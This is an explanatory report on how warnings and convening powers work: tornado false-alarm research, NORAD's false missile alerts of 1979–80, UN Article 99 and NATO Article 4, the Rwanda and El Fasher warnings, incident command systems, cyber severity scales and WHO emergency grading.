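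Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed 804 people by telephone about what they had done during 17 tornadoes or warnings between 2008 and 2010. They called households in an affected county within about a month of each event. Their results imply that if a county's false alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds of a resident taking any protective action were about 18 per cent lower.

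Yet most residents thought false alarms were rare. About 65 per cent rated their frequency at 1 or 2 out of 10, although the official false alarm ratio was above 50 per cent in most areas. People's ratings also didn't predict whether they took action. If distrust explained the result, those who thought false alarms were common should have been more likely to ignore the warning.

The study is weaker than its 804 interviews suggest. Everyone in a county had the same false alarm ratio, so with 17 events, Trainor and colleagues had at most 17 different ratios to compare. They also did not adjust for tornado strength, and residents may have sheltered more readily from violent tornadoes. The researchers urge caution about the result.

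Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in four online surveys of about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States. On average, participants estimated that 39 per cent of warnings in their area were false alarms, when the true average was about 88 per cent. Their estimates were unrelated to their county's real ratio, as in the telephone study, but this time the real ratio did not predict whether they had taken protective action.

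Lim and colleagues found no statistically significant effect, and a rough calculation from their figures suggests that they probably didn't miss a large one. Their data are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 6 per cent in the odds of taking action when the false-alarm ratio is ten points higher. The earlier study found a fall of 18 per cent, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

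The results may differ because Trainor and colleagues asked about one recent storm, while the online surveys asked about a past tornado that people may have remembered less well. False alarms were also so common in the south-east that about 30 per cent of participants lived in counties where every warning in five years had been false. Residents may respond differently to a change in the false-alarm rate from 50 to 60 per cent than to one from 85 to 95 per cent.

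In the online surveys, people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely, not less, to have taken action. This may be because people who follow warnings closely both notice more false alarms and shelter more often. A study by Jauernic and van den Broeke, which Lim and colleagues cite, found the opposite relationship.

When Lim and colleagues asked people how a false alarm would affect them, 58 per cent said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38 per cent said they would second-guess future warnings. When people explained why they had not acted in the past, they cited thinking the storm was no threat about three times as often as doubting the alert.

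The casualty figures are the best reason to take the false alarm effect seriously, because they don't depend on what people remember or say they would do. But even these figures suggest only that some people respond less, and none of these studies shows that the public as a whole has stopped paying attention to tornado warnings.

### Distrust and fatigue

People may ignore an alarm because they don't believe it, or because they hear too many to attend to them all. Distrust depends on the share of alarms that are false, while fatigue depends on the total number, including the true ones.

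People in Carnation, Washington, a town below a dam, seem to distrust its warning sirens. After several false alarms, one resident told Nautilus, "I just don't trust it anymore." The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time the alarm sounded, but nobody else came.

Alarm fatigue is more familiar in hospitals, where a nurse may hear patient monitors sound many times in a shift. The nurse may believe that every alarm has a real cause, such as a loose sensor or a brief change in heart rate, and still respond slowly to an urgent one. More accurate monitors would help a little, but the nurse also needs fewer alarms.

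Tornado warnings are too rare to cause much fatigue. The counties in the online surveys averaged about 13 warnings in five years, and the number of warnings did not predict whether people took action. The US missile warning system handled far more alarms and sorted them into tiers so that senior officials heard about very few.

### Three levels of missile warning

During the Cold War, US satellites detected the heat of missile engines, and ground radars tracked the missiles. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes how four command posts used this information. The most important for warning was the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US–Canadian command that assessed whether an attack was under way.

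The satellites had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so they also picked up other sources of heat. If the data were ambiguous, duty officers at the command posts joined a missile display conference to examine them. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started measures to protect US forces. If the threat persisted, a missile attack conference would bring in the president.

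| Conference | Held from January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment | 4 |
| Missile attack | 0 |

Duty officers held about seven routine conferences a day. If the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had joined each one, he would have had little time for anything else and might soon have stopped paying attention. None of the 147 possible threats was an attack, so the false alarm ratio was 100 per cent. That ratio is unavoidable when a system watches for something that has never happened, and the tiers made it tolerable.

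The four threat assessment conferences had different causes. On 3 October 1979, a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile. The White House military aide William Odom received a call at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he wondered how to use the four or five minutes before the expected strike. The March 1980 conference came after the Soviet Union launched four missiles in a training exercise. The other two, in November 1979 and June 1980, followed errors in NORAD's computers.

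In November, test software simulating a Soviet attack fed its data into the live warning display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a memoir in which Robert Gates, later the defence secretary, describes an aide waking Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, to tell him that 250 missiles were on their way. The aide then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when he learned that other warning systems showed nothing. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but was refused for lack of funds.

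On 3 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip caused a false warning of a missile attack. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. At 2:26 a.m., a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles approaching from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines.

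Officers at all the command posts soon concluded that the data were wrong. Neither the satellites nor the radars had detected a launch, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the data showed different attacks at different posts. Checking the data against independent sensors served the same purpose as the agreement between two detectors in the earlier example.

The duty officer at the Pentagon then convened a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But that level of conference also set off protective measures, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even though NORAD had already confirmed that the alarm was false.

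Three days later, engineers reproduced the fault while trying to find it, and some crews started their engines again. This time, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), officers did not escalate the incident to a threat assessment conference.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people checked the data at every step. But they asked whether the same officers would recognise a real attack if it came just after a run of false data. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, had written after the November alert that false alerts were not rare and that he saw "complacency" about handling them. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that officials might have reacted far more dangerously if the false alerts had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

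Sagan's point about crises is persuasive, because the chance that an alarm is real depends on the situation as well as the equipment. If a crisis raised the weekly chance of the event in the earlier example from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, 83 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be real. Officers would then have good reason to believe a display they would have doubted in a calmer week, so the same faulty chip could do much more damage.

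### Making false alarms less harmful

Explaining a false alarm can help people decide whether to trust the next warning. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note, advises telling the public why a false alarm happened. Trainor and colleagues report that nobody routinely did this for tornado warnings. When they asked people to define a false alarm, 41 per cent described a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen, while 35 per cent described a warning with no good basis. An explanation could show which kind a false alarm was, although the survey did not test whether this would change people's behaviour.

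A misleading explanation may do more harm than none. After the November 1979 alert, officials let reporters believe that the warning had not been urgent enough to report to senior leaders. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, took this to mean that nobody in charge had known about the alert, and complained to President Carter of "a tremendous danger".

The briefing note also recommends including uncertainty in every warning. With a yes-or-no warning, the forecaster must choose one threshold for everyone. A stated probability would let a hospital that needs an hour to move its patients act at 10 per cent, while a family with a cellar could wait until 40 per cent. It would also tell people in advance how often to expect nothing to happen. If a forecaster often gives a 25 per cent chance of a tornado, and no tornado appears in three out of four cases, the forecasts were accurate. But some people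 may take "25 per cent" to mean that they can stay where they are.

False alarms also do less harm when the first response takes little effort and is easy to reverse. Starting a bomber's engines saves minutes if the attack is real, and the crew can switch them off if it isn't. Even so, after June 1980 Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data in most cases before alerting the crews. NORAD also changed the format of its test message. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes a new off-site centre for testing software.

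A step that is easy for one side to take may still alarm the other. Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see US forces going on alert and put their own forces on alert, setting off a chain reaction. A defence official said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones, but could not promise that such a chain reaction wouldn't happen.

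## Who can call an international meeting, and do warnings of war lead to action?

NORAD's duty officers could call a conference within minutes because a procedure specified who had to join. When war threatens, governments need a similar rule for who can call them together. Two of the best-known rules are Article 99 of the United Nations (UN) Charter, which gives this power to the Secretary-General, and Article 4 of the treaty that founded the NATO military alliance, which gives it to every member.

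### The Secretary-General's power

The UN Security Council has 15 members and can impose sanctions or authorise military force. Article 99 lets the Secretary-General bring to the Council's attention "any matter which in his opinion may threaten" international peace and security. Rule 3 of the Council's procedure then requires its president to call a meeting, but the Council does not have to decide anything once it meets. A resolution needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it.

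The standard of evidence is one person's opinion, so a Secretary-General could use Article 99 long before anyone could prove a famine under the IPC's criteria. They hardly ever do. Counts of its use nevertheless run from four to more than a hundred, according to Sievers and Daws (2026), in *As Secretary-General candidates are encouraged to act under Article 99*. JURIST's *Article 99 of the UN Charter* (2024) gives the lowest figure, counting only formal and explicit invocations. The highest counts include almost any occasion on which a Secretary-General raised a matter unprompted. Sievers and Daws list these as the cases worth arguing about:

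| Crisis | Secretary-General | Link to Article 99 | What the Council did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950 | Lie | He said three months later that he had invoked it | Was already meeting at the United States' request |
| Congo, 1960 | Hammarskjöld | His letter used the article's wording, and he named it at the meeting | Met the same day |
| Tunisia, 1961 | Hammarskjöld | He named it in a speech | Was already meeting at Tunisia's request |
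| East Pakistan, 1971 | Thant | He named it in December, in a report that reprinted his July memorandum | Met in December, after war had broken out |
| Cyprus, 1974 | Waldheim | His letter asked for a meeting without naming it | Met the same day; Cyprus had also asked |
| Lebanon, 1976 | Waldheim | Unpublished letter, wording disputed | Held no formal meeting on Lebanon for the rest of the year |
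| US hostages in Iran, 1979 | Waldheim | His letter mentioned only his "responsibility under the Charter" | Met two days later |
| Iran–Iraq war, 1980 | Waldheim | He wrote twice without naming it | Met after Mexico and Norway asked |
| Iran–Iraq war, 1987 | Pérez de Cuéllar | He called for consultations without naming it | Later ordered a ceasefire |
| Lebanon, 1989 | Pérez de Cuéllar | His letter did not name it, but he later called it an invocation | Met the same day |
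| Myanmar, 2017 | Guterres | He wrote officially but said he "didn't invoke formally" | Held a public briefing |
| Gaza, 2023 | Guterres | His letter named it | Met two days later |

Only the Gaza letter certainly named Article 99. Naming it can matter, because the Council's president has to call a meeting only if the Secretary-General is acting under that article. In 1976, Arab governments did not want the Council to take up Lebanon's civil war, and the New York Times suggested that Waldheim had left out the article to avoid forcing a meeting. Sievers and Daws accept that he did not cite it, but *In 1976, Waldheim wrote an unpublished letter on Lebanon citing Art. 99*, a page on the same website (The Procedure of the UN Security Council), states that he did. If that page is right, the Council ignored its own rule requiring a meeting.

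The Congo letter is the best example of the power leading to action. On 13 July 1960 Hammarskjöld asked the Council to meet at 8:30 that evening. Security Council Report's *Article 99 and Providing the Security Council with Early Warning* (2019) records that the Council authorised a UN military operation the next day.

The three Secretaries-General who served from 1992 to 2016 never formally invoked Article 99, partly because they seldom needed it to get a meeting. Kofi Annan's spokesperson explained in 2002 that a phone call had replaced the formal letter. Any Council member or other UN member can also ask for a meeting, so the Secretary-General's power matters most when no government is willing to ask.

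Invoking the article is also risky. Sievers and Daws point out that a Secretary-General looks ineffectual if the meeting achieves nothing, and risks being accused of a double standard for invoking the article for one war and not another. The Council may take the letter as criticism, and the publicity can hinder quiet diplomacy. The Secretary-General also needs the permanent members' support to be reappointed. Waldheim sent his Lebanon letter months before he hoped to win a second term.

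An internal UN review of the last phase of Sri Lanka's civil war recommended more regular and explicit use of Article 99. In November 2010 the United Kingdom started a gentler method, monthly "horizon-scanning" briefings in which UN officials could raise any situation that worried them. The briefings met much the same resistance as Article 99. Governments objected to being discussed, and the briefings ended after December 2013.

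### Gaza, December 2023

Guterres sent his letter on 6 December 2023, two months into the war between Israel and Hamas. He warned of a humanitarian catastrophe and appealed for a ceasefire. The Council already knew about the war. It had discussed the Middle East in private two days earlier and had voted on seven draft resolutions about the crisis, adopting one. Since the Council was already meeting, Sievers and Daws conclude that he was pressing it to act.

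Before the Council met, Just Security, a US law and policy forum, predicted that the letter would lead to one more meeting without changing the politics, and that a veto was likely. The Council met on the morning of Friday 8 December and voted that afternoon on a resolution from the United Arab Emirates demanding a humanitarian ceasefire. Thirteen members voted in favour, the United Kingdom abstained and the United States vetoed it (United Nations, *US vetoes resolution on Gaza which called for 'immediate humanitarian ceasefire'*, 2023).

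The letter may have done a little more than Just Security expected. The Emirates had started drafting earlier but circulated the text only after Guterres wrote, so he may have brought the vote forward. Many governments in the General Assembly praised him for the letter. But the Council did not demand a ceasefire until 25 March 2024, when the United States abstained instead of using its veto, a change Guterres could not have brought about by calling another meeting.

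### NATO's Article 4

Any NATO member can call a consultation under Article 4, which commits members to "consult together" whenever one of them believes that a member's territory, independence or security is under threat. They consult in the North Atlantic Council, where every member has a seat and all decisions need consensus. A NATO official told Airforce Technology that these consultations "do not prejudge any further action".

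NATO's *The consultation process and Article 4*, last updated in September 2025, lists nine invocations since 1949. Reports on a missile incident in Poland in November 2026 mention no later invocation. Türkiye made the first request in February 2003 and four more by 2020, mostly over the war in Syria. Poland invoked the article in 2014 and again, with seven other countries, on 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Poland and Estonia each made a request in September 2025.

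Some of the consultations led to action. In 2003 NATO sent defensive equipment to Türkiye in case the coming war in Iraq spread, although Belgium, France and Germany initially delayed the decision. After Syrian shells killed five Turkish civilians in October 2012, Türkiye asked for consultations and later for Patriot air-defence missiles, which NATO agreed to deploy. In 2015, by contrast, Türkiye asked for consultations partly to inform its allies of what it was already doing.

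The table shows how quickly the North Atlantic Council met after the three most recent incidents.

| Incident | Article 4 request | Council meeting | Days from incident to meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian drones over Poland, 10 September 2025 | 10 September | 10 September | 0 |
| Russian fighter jets over Estonia, 19 September 2025 | 19 September | 23 September | 4 |
| Russian missiles in Poland, 20 November 2026 | None | 23 November | 3 |

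Poland got its meeting on the day it asked, and two days later NATO announced an operation to strengthen air defence on its eastern flank. Estonia waited four days, and the UN Security Council met about the jets that prompted its request before NATO did. The wait for the Polish meeting of 2026 was a day shorter than Estonia's, even without a formal request, so invoking Article 4 evidently isn't what makes NATO meet quickly.

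Poland had planned to invoke NATO's Article 4 in 2026 but settled for an extraordinary meeting. One explanation, given in Kommersant's *Rapporteur*, which relays reporting by a Brussels newsletter of that name, is that the office of NATO's Secretary General had advised members to hold back because frequent use would make Article 4 meaningless. Defence24's *Russian missiles in Poland. Allies cautious over NATO Article 4* cites a Reuters report that some European members were unsure how much support the United States would give. Saving Article 4 for serious incidents would address the first concern but not the second. Members who doubt American support may avoid invoking it most when an incident is serious, since a visible split would then do the most damage.

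The extraordinary meeting produced a response. NATO's ambassadors held Russia fully responsible, and the alliance's top commander authorised the deployment of a surveillance aircraft, according to the statement quoted in Enikos' *Στο πλευρό της Πολωνίας το NATO* (2026). The Kremlin denies the accusations. Polish politicians had also called for shooting down approaching missiles while they were still over Ukraine. But ABC News' *Russian missile incident in Poland poses a new challenge to NATO* (2026) reports that NATO's Secretary General, Mark Rutte, said on 1 December that "there is no consensus on this".

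Foreign ministers met the next day and could not agree on a firmer response or even a joint statement (Digi24's *NATO, divizată în privința unui răspuns mai ferm la provocările Rusiei*). The eastern members feared that doing nothing would encourage Russia. The United States warned against letting the war spread (PBS News' *Rubio warns against widening the Ukraine war as Poland seeks missile shootdowns*, 2026). After two high-level NATO meetings within 12 days of the incident, members still disagreed over shooting down missiles.

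### Comparing the two rights

| | Article 99 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | One official | Each of NATO's 32 members |
| Evidence required | The Secretary-General's opinion | One member's opinion |
| What it obliges | A meeting of the Security Council | Consultation among the members |
| What joint action needs | Nine votes out of 15 and no veto | Consensus |
| Main cost to the user | Loss of standing with governments | Exposing a split among allies |

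A threatened country has a strong reason to invoke Article 4 because its own territory is at stake. The Secretary-General has to risk relations with governments on behalf of people who may have no government speaking for them. This difference may help to explain why NATO's members have invoked Article 4 nine times since 2003, while Secretaries-General have formally invoked Article 99 once. The WHO's Director-General is in a similar position to the Secretary-General when deciding whether to convene an Emergency Committee.

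Both rights allow their holders to act on suspicion alone, but the holders mostly wait for violence. Türkiye's 2003 request is the clearest exception, since it came more than five weeks before the invasion of Iraq. Neither right lets its holders make others act. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is also only for communication.

### Two explanations for ignored warnings

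A meeting can be late because nobody saw the danger or because nobody wanted to discuss it. *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*, a 1997 report by the political scientists Alexander George and Jane Holl for the Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict, argues that governments often have some warning of a conflict and fail to respond. Early signs are ambiguous, leaders are busy with crises that have already broken out, and the stakes may look too small to justify acting. Taking a warning seriously may also force leaders to make a decision they would rather avoid. Better intelligence can't remove that reluctance, and may even strengthen it by producing earlier warnings, which tend to be less certain.

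*Warning about War*, by Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto, puts more of the responsibility on the people who warn. It treats a warning as an attempt to persuade. Its success depends on who gives it, whether the recipient trusts them, how well they support their claim and whether they propose a feasible response. Many warnings are vague, late or poorly argued. After a catastrophe, it is easy to pick out the one accurate warning and forget how many other messages were competing with it.

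The two accounts overlap, since a reluctant minister will find it easier to dismiss a weak warning. But if the main problem is poor persuasion, a specific, well-supported and timely warning should usually get a response, whereas if it is reluctance, even a warning like that will often fail.

### Rwanda, 1994

On 11 January 1994 General Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, sent a cable to Maurice Baril, the military adviser at UN headquarters. An informant who trained a militia linked to the ruling party had told the peacekeepers that he had orders to register all the Tutsi in Kigali, the capital. He suspected the purpose was to exterminate them, and said his men could kill up to 1,000 people in 20 minutes. The militia also planned to kill Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw its troops. The informant offered to reveal a store of at least 135 weapons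 in return for protection. Dallaire wanted to seize the weapons within 36 hours.

The UN's peacekeeping department, which Kofi Annan then headed, refused. Its officials held that a raid went beyond the mission's mandate, although the mandate included helping to keep Kigali secure as part of an agreement to keep weapons out of the city. They told Dallaire and the mission's political head, Jacques-Roger Booh-Booh, to take the information to President Juvénal Habyarimana, whose party was linked to the militia. They also told the two men to brief the Belgian, French and US ambassadors in Kigali.

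So three governments heard the allegations, two of them permanent members of the Security Council. The Secretariat did not pass the informant's account to the full Council, and some elected members later complained. One difficulty was that Rwanda's government had joined the Council that month, so a briefing would have reached the people under suspicion. The department had already decided to inform Rwanda's president, however.

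The genocide began on 7 April, 86 days after the cable, and killed about 800,000 people. Militiamen and soldiers murdered Tutsi across the country, along with Hutu who opposed the killing. Government soldiers killed ten Belgian peacekeepers on the first day, and Belgium then withdrew its troops, much as the informant had predicted.

The explanation from Meyer and his co-authors fits part of this story. The cable relied on a single informant whom nobody had fully checked, and Dallaire wrote that it might be a trap. Its subject line was a request to protect the informant and didn't mention a possible genocide. Security Council Report notes that people later blamed the UN's failure partly on its lack of early warning and risk analysis. UN headquarters was certainly poor at judging such information. But uncertainty was a reason to investigate the claims, and an independent UN inquiry concluded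 in 1999 that they were serious enough to share with the whole Council.

George and Holl's explanation fits the refusal at least as well. Eighteen American soldiers had died three months earlier in a battle in Mogadishu, during a UN-backed intervention in Somalia, and officials in New York feared another disaster. The Security Council's vote on 21 April is stronger evidence of reluctance. The Council voted to cut the peacekeeping force to about 270 when the killing was already public knowledge, and two weeks of massacres had made the danger at least as obvious as a clearer cable in January could have.

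The Council might still have responded better in January, because Dallaire was asking for much less than would be needed in April. He already had troops in Kigali and wanted permission to seize one store of weapons, whereas stopping the genocide in April would have required governments to send soldiers into the middle of it. Nobody knows whether a raid would have prevented the killing, since there were other weapons and the militia also used machetes.

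### El Fasher, 2024–25

The warnings about El Fasher were far clearer. The city was the army's last major stronghold in Sudan's Darfur region, and the paramilitary RSF began besieging it in the spring of 2024. On 29 April that year, the US ambassador to the UN warned that a large-scale massacre there was imminent. She had good reason, because in 2023 the RSF and allied militias had killed thousands of people in El Geneina, another city in Darfur.

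On 13 June 2024 the Security Council demanded that the RSF end its siege of El Fasher, but the RSF continued it. In April 2025 the RSF captured the nearby Zamzam camp, where famine had been found in 2024, and killed hundreds of people. By late August, Yale University researchers could see on satellite images that the RSF was building an earth wall around El Fasher, which would trap anyone trying to leave. The UN estimated that 260,000 civilians were still inside. The city fell on 26 October 2025, 500 days after the Council's demand, and RSF fighters massacred civilians in the streets and in a hospital. The Council held an emergency meeting four days later.

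These warnings named the place and the likely killers, gave evidence and came almost 18 months early, so by Meyer and his co-authors' account they should have been fairly persuasive. But the city held out through several forecasts of its fall, and some governments may have treated the later ones as false alarms. Few of the warnings also came with a plan that a government was both able and willing to carry out.

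More direct evidence shows what governments were unwilling to do. In October 2024, Guterres told the Council that conditions did not exist for a UN force to protect civilians. The following month, Russia vetoed a resolution calling for an end to the fighting and better protection of civilians. UN investigators had already described allegations that the United Arab Emirates was arming the RSF as credible. The Emirates denies arming it. Any government that wanted to stop the siege would have had to confront a wealthy partner or send troops into a war.

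Guterres did not invoke Article 99 over Sudan. According to Sievers and Daws, this was already causing some unease in December 2023, when he invoked it over Gaza and the Council was paying much less attention to Sudan. A letter then might have put Sudan on front pages and made it harder for governments to stay silent about arms supplies. By June 2024 the Council was meeting about El Fasher and had made a clear demand. At another meeting, Guterres could have asked who would enforce it, but he had no power to make anyone do so.

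### When a meeting is what is missing

A right to convene helps when governments would act together but nobody has brought them together. The Congo in 1960 was close to such a case, since the Council authorised an operation within a day of Hammarskjöld's letter. Rwanda in January 1994 might have been another, but only the Secretary-General could have used Article 99, and his peacekeeping department had handled the cable without involving the Council. The right is therefore of little use unless warnings reach the person who holds it. Giving the right to more people, as NATO does, makes it less likely that one office can block a warning.

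It can also put pressure on a body that is already meeting, as Guterres tried to do over Gaza. The vote at least showed publicly that the United States was blocking a ceasefire. It also showed other governments that they would do better to try to change the US position than to call for more meetings.

Guterres told the Council in May 2026 that no reform could "substitute for political will", as Aydogan (2026) reports in *UN chief warns UN Charter principles under 'profound strain'*. The siege of El Fasher supports his claim. But political will depends on what people are asked to do. In January 1994, for example, nobody asked the Council whether Dallaire could seize 135 weapons.

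## Can a standing crisis structure bring people together faster?

Even when someone has the right to call a meeting, the people who come need to know who is in charge. Fire services decide this beforehand using the incident command system, a standard way to organise people from different agencies who may never have worked together. The WHO and many internet companies now use versions of it.

### Lessons from the 1970 wildfires

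In 1970, wildfires in California burned more than half a million acres in 13 days, destroyed 700 structures and killed 16 people, according to FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*. The agencies wanted to cooperate but found it hard. The US Forest Service's *Incident Command System* lists incompatible radios, different terms for the same things, too many people reporting to one supervisor and unclear lines of authority. The worst problem was probably that nobody had set clear objectives.

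Congress funded research into a better system in 1971. The fire agencies agreed on common terms and procedures in 1976, and by 1981 the major agencies in Southern California were using the system widely. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the federal government required emergency agencies across the country to adopt it.

The system has five functions: command, operations, planning, logistics, and finance and administration. The first qualified person to arrive takes command and handles all five until the incident becomes too big for one person, then appoints others to take over particular functions. A more senior officer who arrives later takes command only after a briefing and an announcement, so there is always one known commander.

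Each supervisor normally has three to seven subordinates. If each report takes two minutes, a commander needs an hour to hear from 30 people but only ten minutes to hear from five. With five subordinates each, a commander and two layers of supervisors can direct 125 firefighters.

When several agencies share legal responsibility, they form a unified command. Each sends a representative, the representatives agree on one set of objectives, and a single operations chief directs the work.

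Filling roles in advance settles who runs the response, but a plan also has to list what each person may decide. Oroville had an incident commander, but it was unclear who could declare an emergency.

### The US cyber incident scale

Severity levels set rules for bringing in more people as an incident gets worse. The White House's 2016 directive *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* set out how federal agencies should work together on cyberattacks and other computer incidents. A severity scale from 0 to 5 accompanies it. Defense Daily's *Cyber Incident Schema* describes the top levels, and AMU Edge's *White House releases new Cyber Incident Severity Schema* describes the lowest.

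| Level | Name | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Emergency | Imminent threat to wide-scale critical infrastructure, the national government or lives |
| 4 | Severe | Likely to have a significant impact |
| 3 | High | Likely to have a demonstrable impact |
| 2 | Medium | May have an impact |
| 1 | Low | Unlikely to have an impact |
| 0 | Baseline | Unsubstantiated or inconsequential |

An incident at level 3 or above counts as "significant", and the government can form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. Senior committees of the National Security Council can order one, as can the Cyber Response Group, a standing policy body. Two or more of the Response Group's member agencies can also request one. The directive assigns the main jobs in advance. The Justice Department leads the investigation, the Department of Homeland Security helps victims protect their systems, and the Office of the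 Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence. The *NCIRP Update Public Comment Draft* (2025), a proposed revision of the national response plan by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, keeps both groups.

According to the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan*, the scale is meant to provide a common view of how severe an incident is, how urgent the response is, how senior its coordinators should be and how much to invest. But CISSM's *Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019), a University of Maryland policy brief, argues that the directive provided no standard method for ranking incidents. One agency could reasonably rate an attack 2 and another rate it 3, and they would then disagree about whether it was significant enough for a coordination group.

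CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* (2023) promise a risk rating, based on a scoring system, within an hour for incidents that federal agencies report, but that hour starts only when somebody reports the incident. In December 2020, agencies announced a coordination group three days after the public learned that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network software, but the infected updates had been going out since March.

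### Who gets woken up?

Companies that run large online services keep engineers on call day and night. When something breaks, software "pages" one of them by ringing their phone until they answer. Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) gives typical response times of 5 minutes for the most urgent services and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. O'Reilly's *The Incident Management System (IMS)*, a chapter in a book for on-call engineers, teaches the fire services' system.

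Many companies number their levels in the opposite direction from the cyber scale, with the lowest number for the worst incidents. Suppose a payments company uses these three:

| Level | Condition | Who gets a page | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A small share of payments fails | The payments engineer on call | 30 minutes |
| 2 | Many payments fail | Also an incident commander and a database engineer | 15 minutes |
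| 1 | Customers are losing money | Also a senior executive | 5 minutes |

Any employee may raise the level, but only the commander may lower it. One night might then go as follows:

| Time | What happens | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | Monitoring software finds that 2 per cent of payments are failing and pages the payments engineer | 3 |
| 02:04 | The engineer answers | 3 |
| 02:10 | Failures reach 15 per cent, and the engineer raises the level | 2 |
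| 02:14 | The commander answers and takes charge, so the engineer can go back to looking for the fault | 2 |
| 02:18 | A customer service agent hears that the company is charging people twice, and raises the level | 1 |
| 02:22 | The executive joins the call | 1 |
| 02:23 | The database engineer has still not answered, so the software pages a backup | 1 |
| 02:26 | The commander stops all payments, which the plan allows at level 1 | 1 |
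| 03:05 | Engineers reverse a faulty update and restart payments | 1 |
| 03:35 | After half an hour without errors, the commander lowers the level | 3 |

The agent who raised the level to 1 had information the engineers lacked. If she had needed a manager's approval, the company would have kept charging people twice while she looked for a manager. The higher level also shortened the database engineer's deadline. Otherwise, that engineer's backup would have slept until at least 02:25.

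Raising the level should be easier than lowering it because one mistake costs far more than the other. Suppose that waking extra people needlessly costs the company $1,000, while working without them when they are needed costs $19,000. By the F / (F + M) rule, the higher level is worthwhile whenever the chance of needing it is above 1,000 / 20,000, or 5 per cent. A single worrying report may be enough to raise the chance above that. To lower the level again, the commander has to be at least 95 per cent sure that the danger is over.

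A November 2025 outage at the internet company Cloudflare shows why it matters that responders wait before standing down. The company had distributed a faulty file to the machines that carry its customers' traffic. Prince (2025) explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that software produced a new version of the file every five minutes, sometimes good and sometimes bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again. If responders had been sent home at the first recovery, they would have had to be called back minutes later.

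Customers' traffic began to fail at 11:28, and staff opened an incident call at 11:35. But engineers first suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, happened to go down at the same time. They were confident of the cause by 13:37 and fixed the main problem at 14:30. Opening the call instantly could have saved only about seven of the 182 minutes between the first failures and that fix, unless it had also brought in the right expert sooner.

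Cloudflare took longer to reach its top incident level in an earlier outage. Hartman and Desai (2025), in *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025*, report that one team declared an incident at 17:52. At 18:06, staff combined several teams' incidents into one and raised it to P1, the second-highest priority. They raised it to P0 at 18:21, 29 minutes after the first declaration, once the severity of the impact was clear. By 18:43, engineers were looking for ways to work without the failed storage system, part of which ran on another company's equipment. Services started to recover at 20:23, when that storage did. Cloudflare has since revised its incident management and its emergency "break glass" procedures.

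### WHO's internal grades

The WHO has a severity scale separate from the PHEIC and can use it without asking the affected government. Its *Emergency response framework* (2024) sets three grades, for a limited, a moderate and a major response. Staff consider grading an event if they rate its risk as high or very high, if it probably needs a WHO response, or if a government asks for help. Any level of the organisation can start the process, but the country office, regional office and headquarters then have to agree on a grade in a conference call.

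The framework sets a deadline for most steps:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The government replies to a request to verify the event | 24 hours |
| WHO staff assess the risk | Ideally 72 hours from verification |
| The three offices agree on a grade | 24 hours from the assessment |
| An incident manager and a team are in place | 24 hours from grading |

If everyone used the full time allowed, a team would be in place six days after the first request. In practice, verification can take longer. According to a WHO briefing, 67 per cent of replies in 2022 took 24 to 48 hours, which suggests that many governments missed the deadline.

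The WHO can start responding to an emergency before grading it. According to its *Assessment and Grading*, it immediately reassigns staff in the country office and begins work, then settles the grade within 24 hours. It can spend up to $50,000 from its contingency fund on early action before grading. After grading, it aims to release up to $500,000 within 24 hours of approving a request. Under its "no regrets" policy, the WHO would rather send too many people and too much money at the start than not enough.

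On 1 January 2020, the WHO set up an incident management team for the unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, one day after learning of it and 29 days before declaring a PHEIC. But the WHO can still be slow to grade an emergency. In 2014 it gave the West African Ebola outbreak its top grade only in late July, about four months after being notified.

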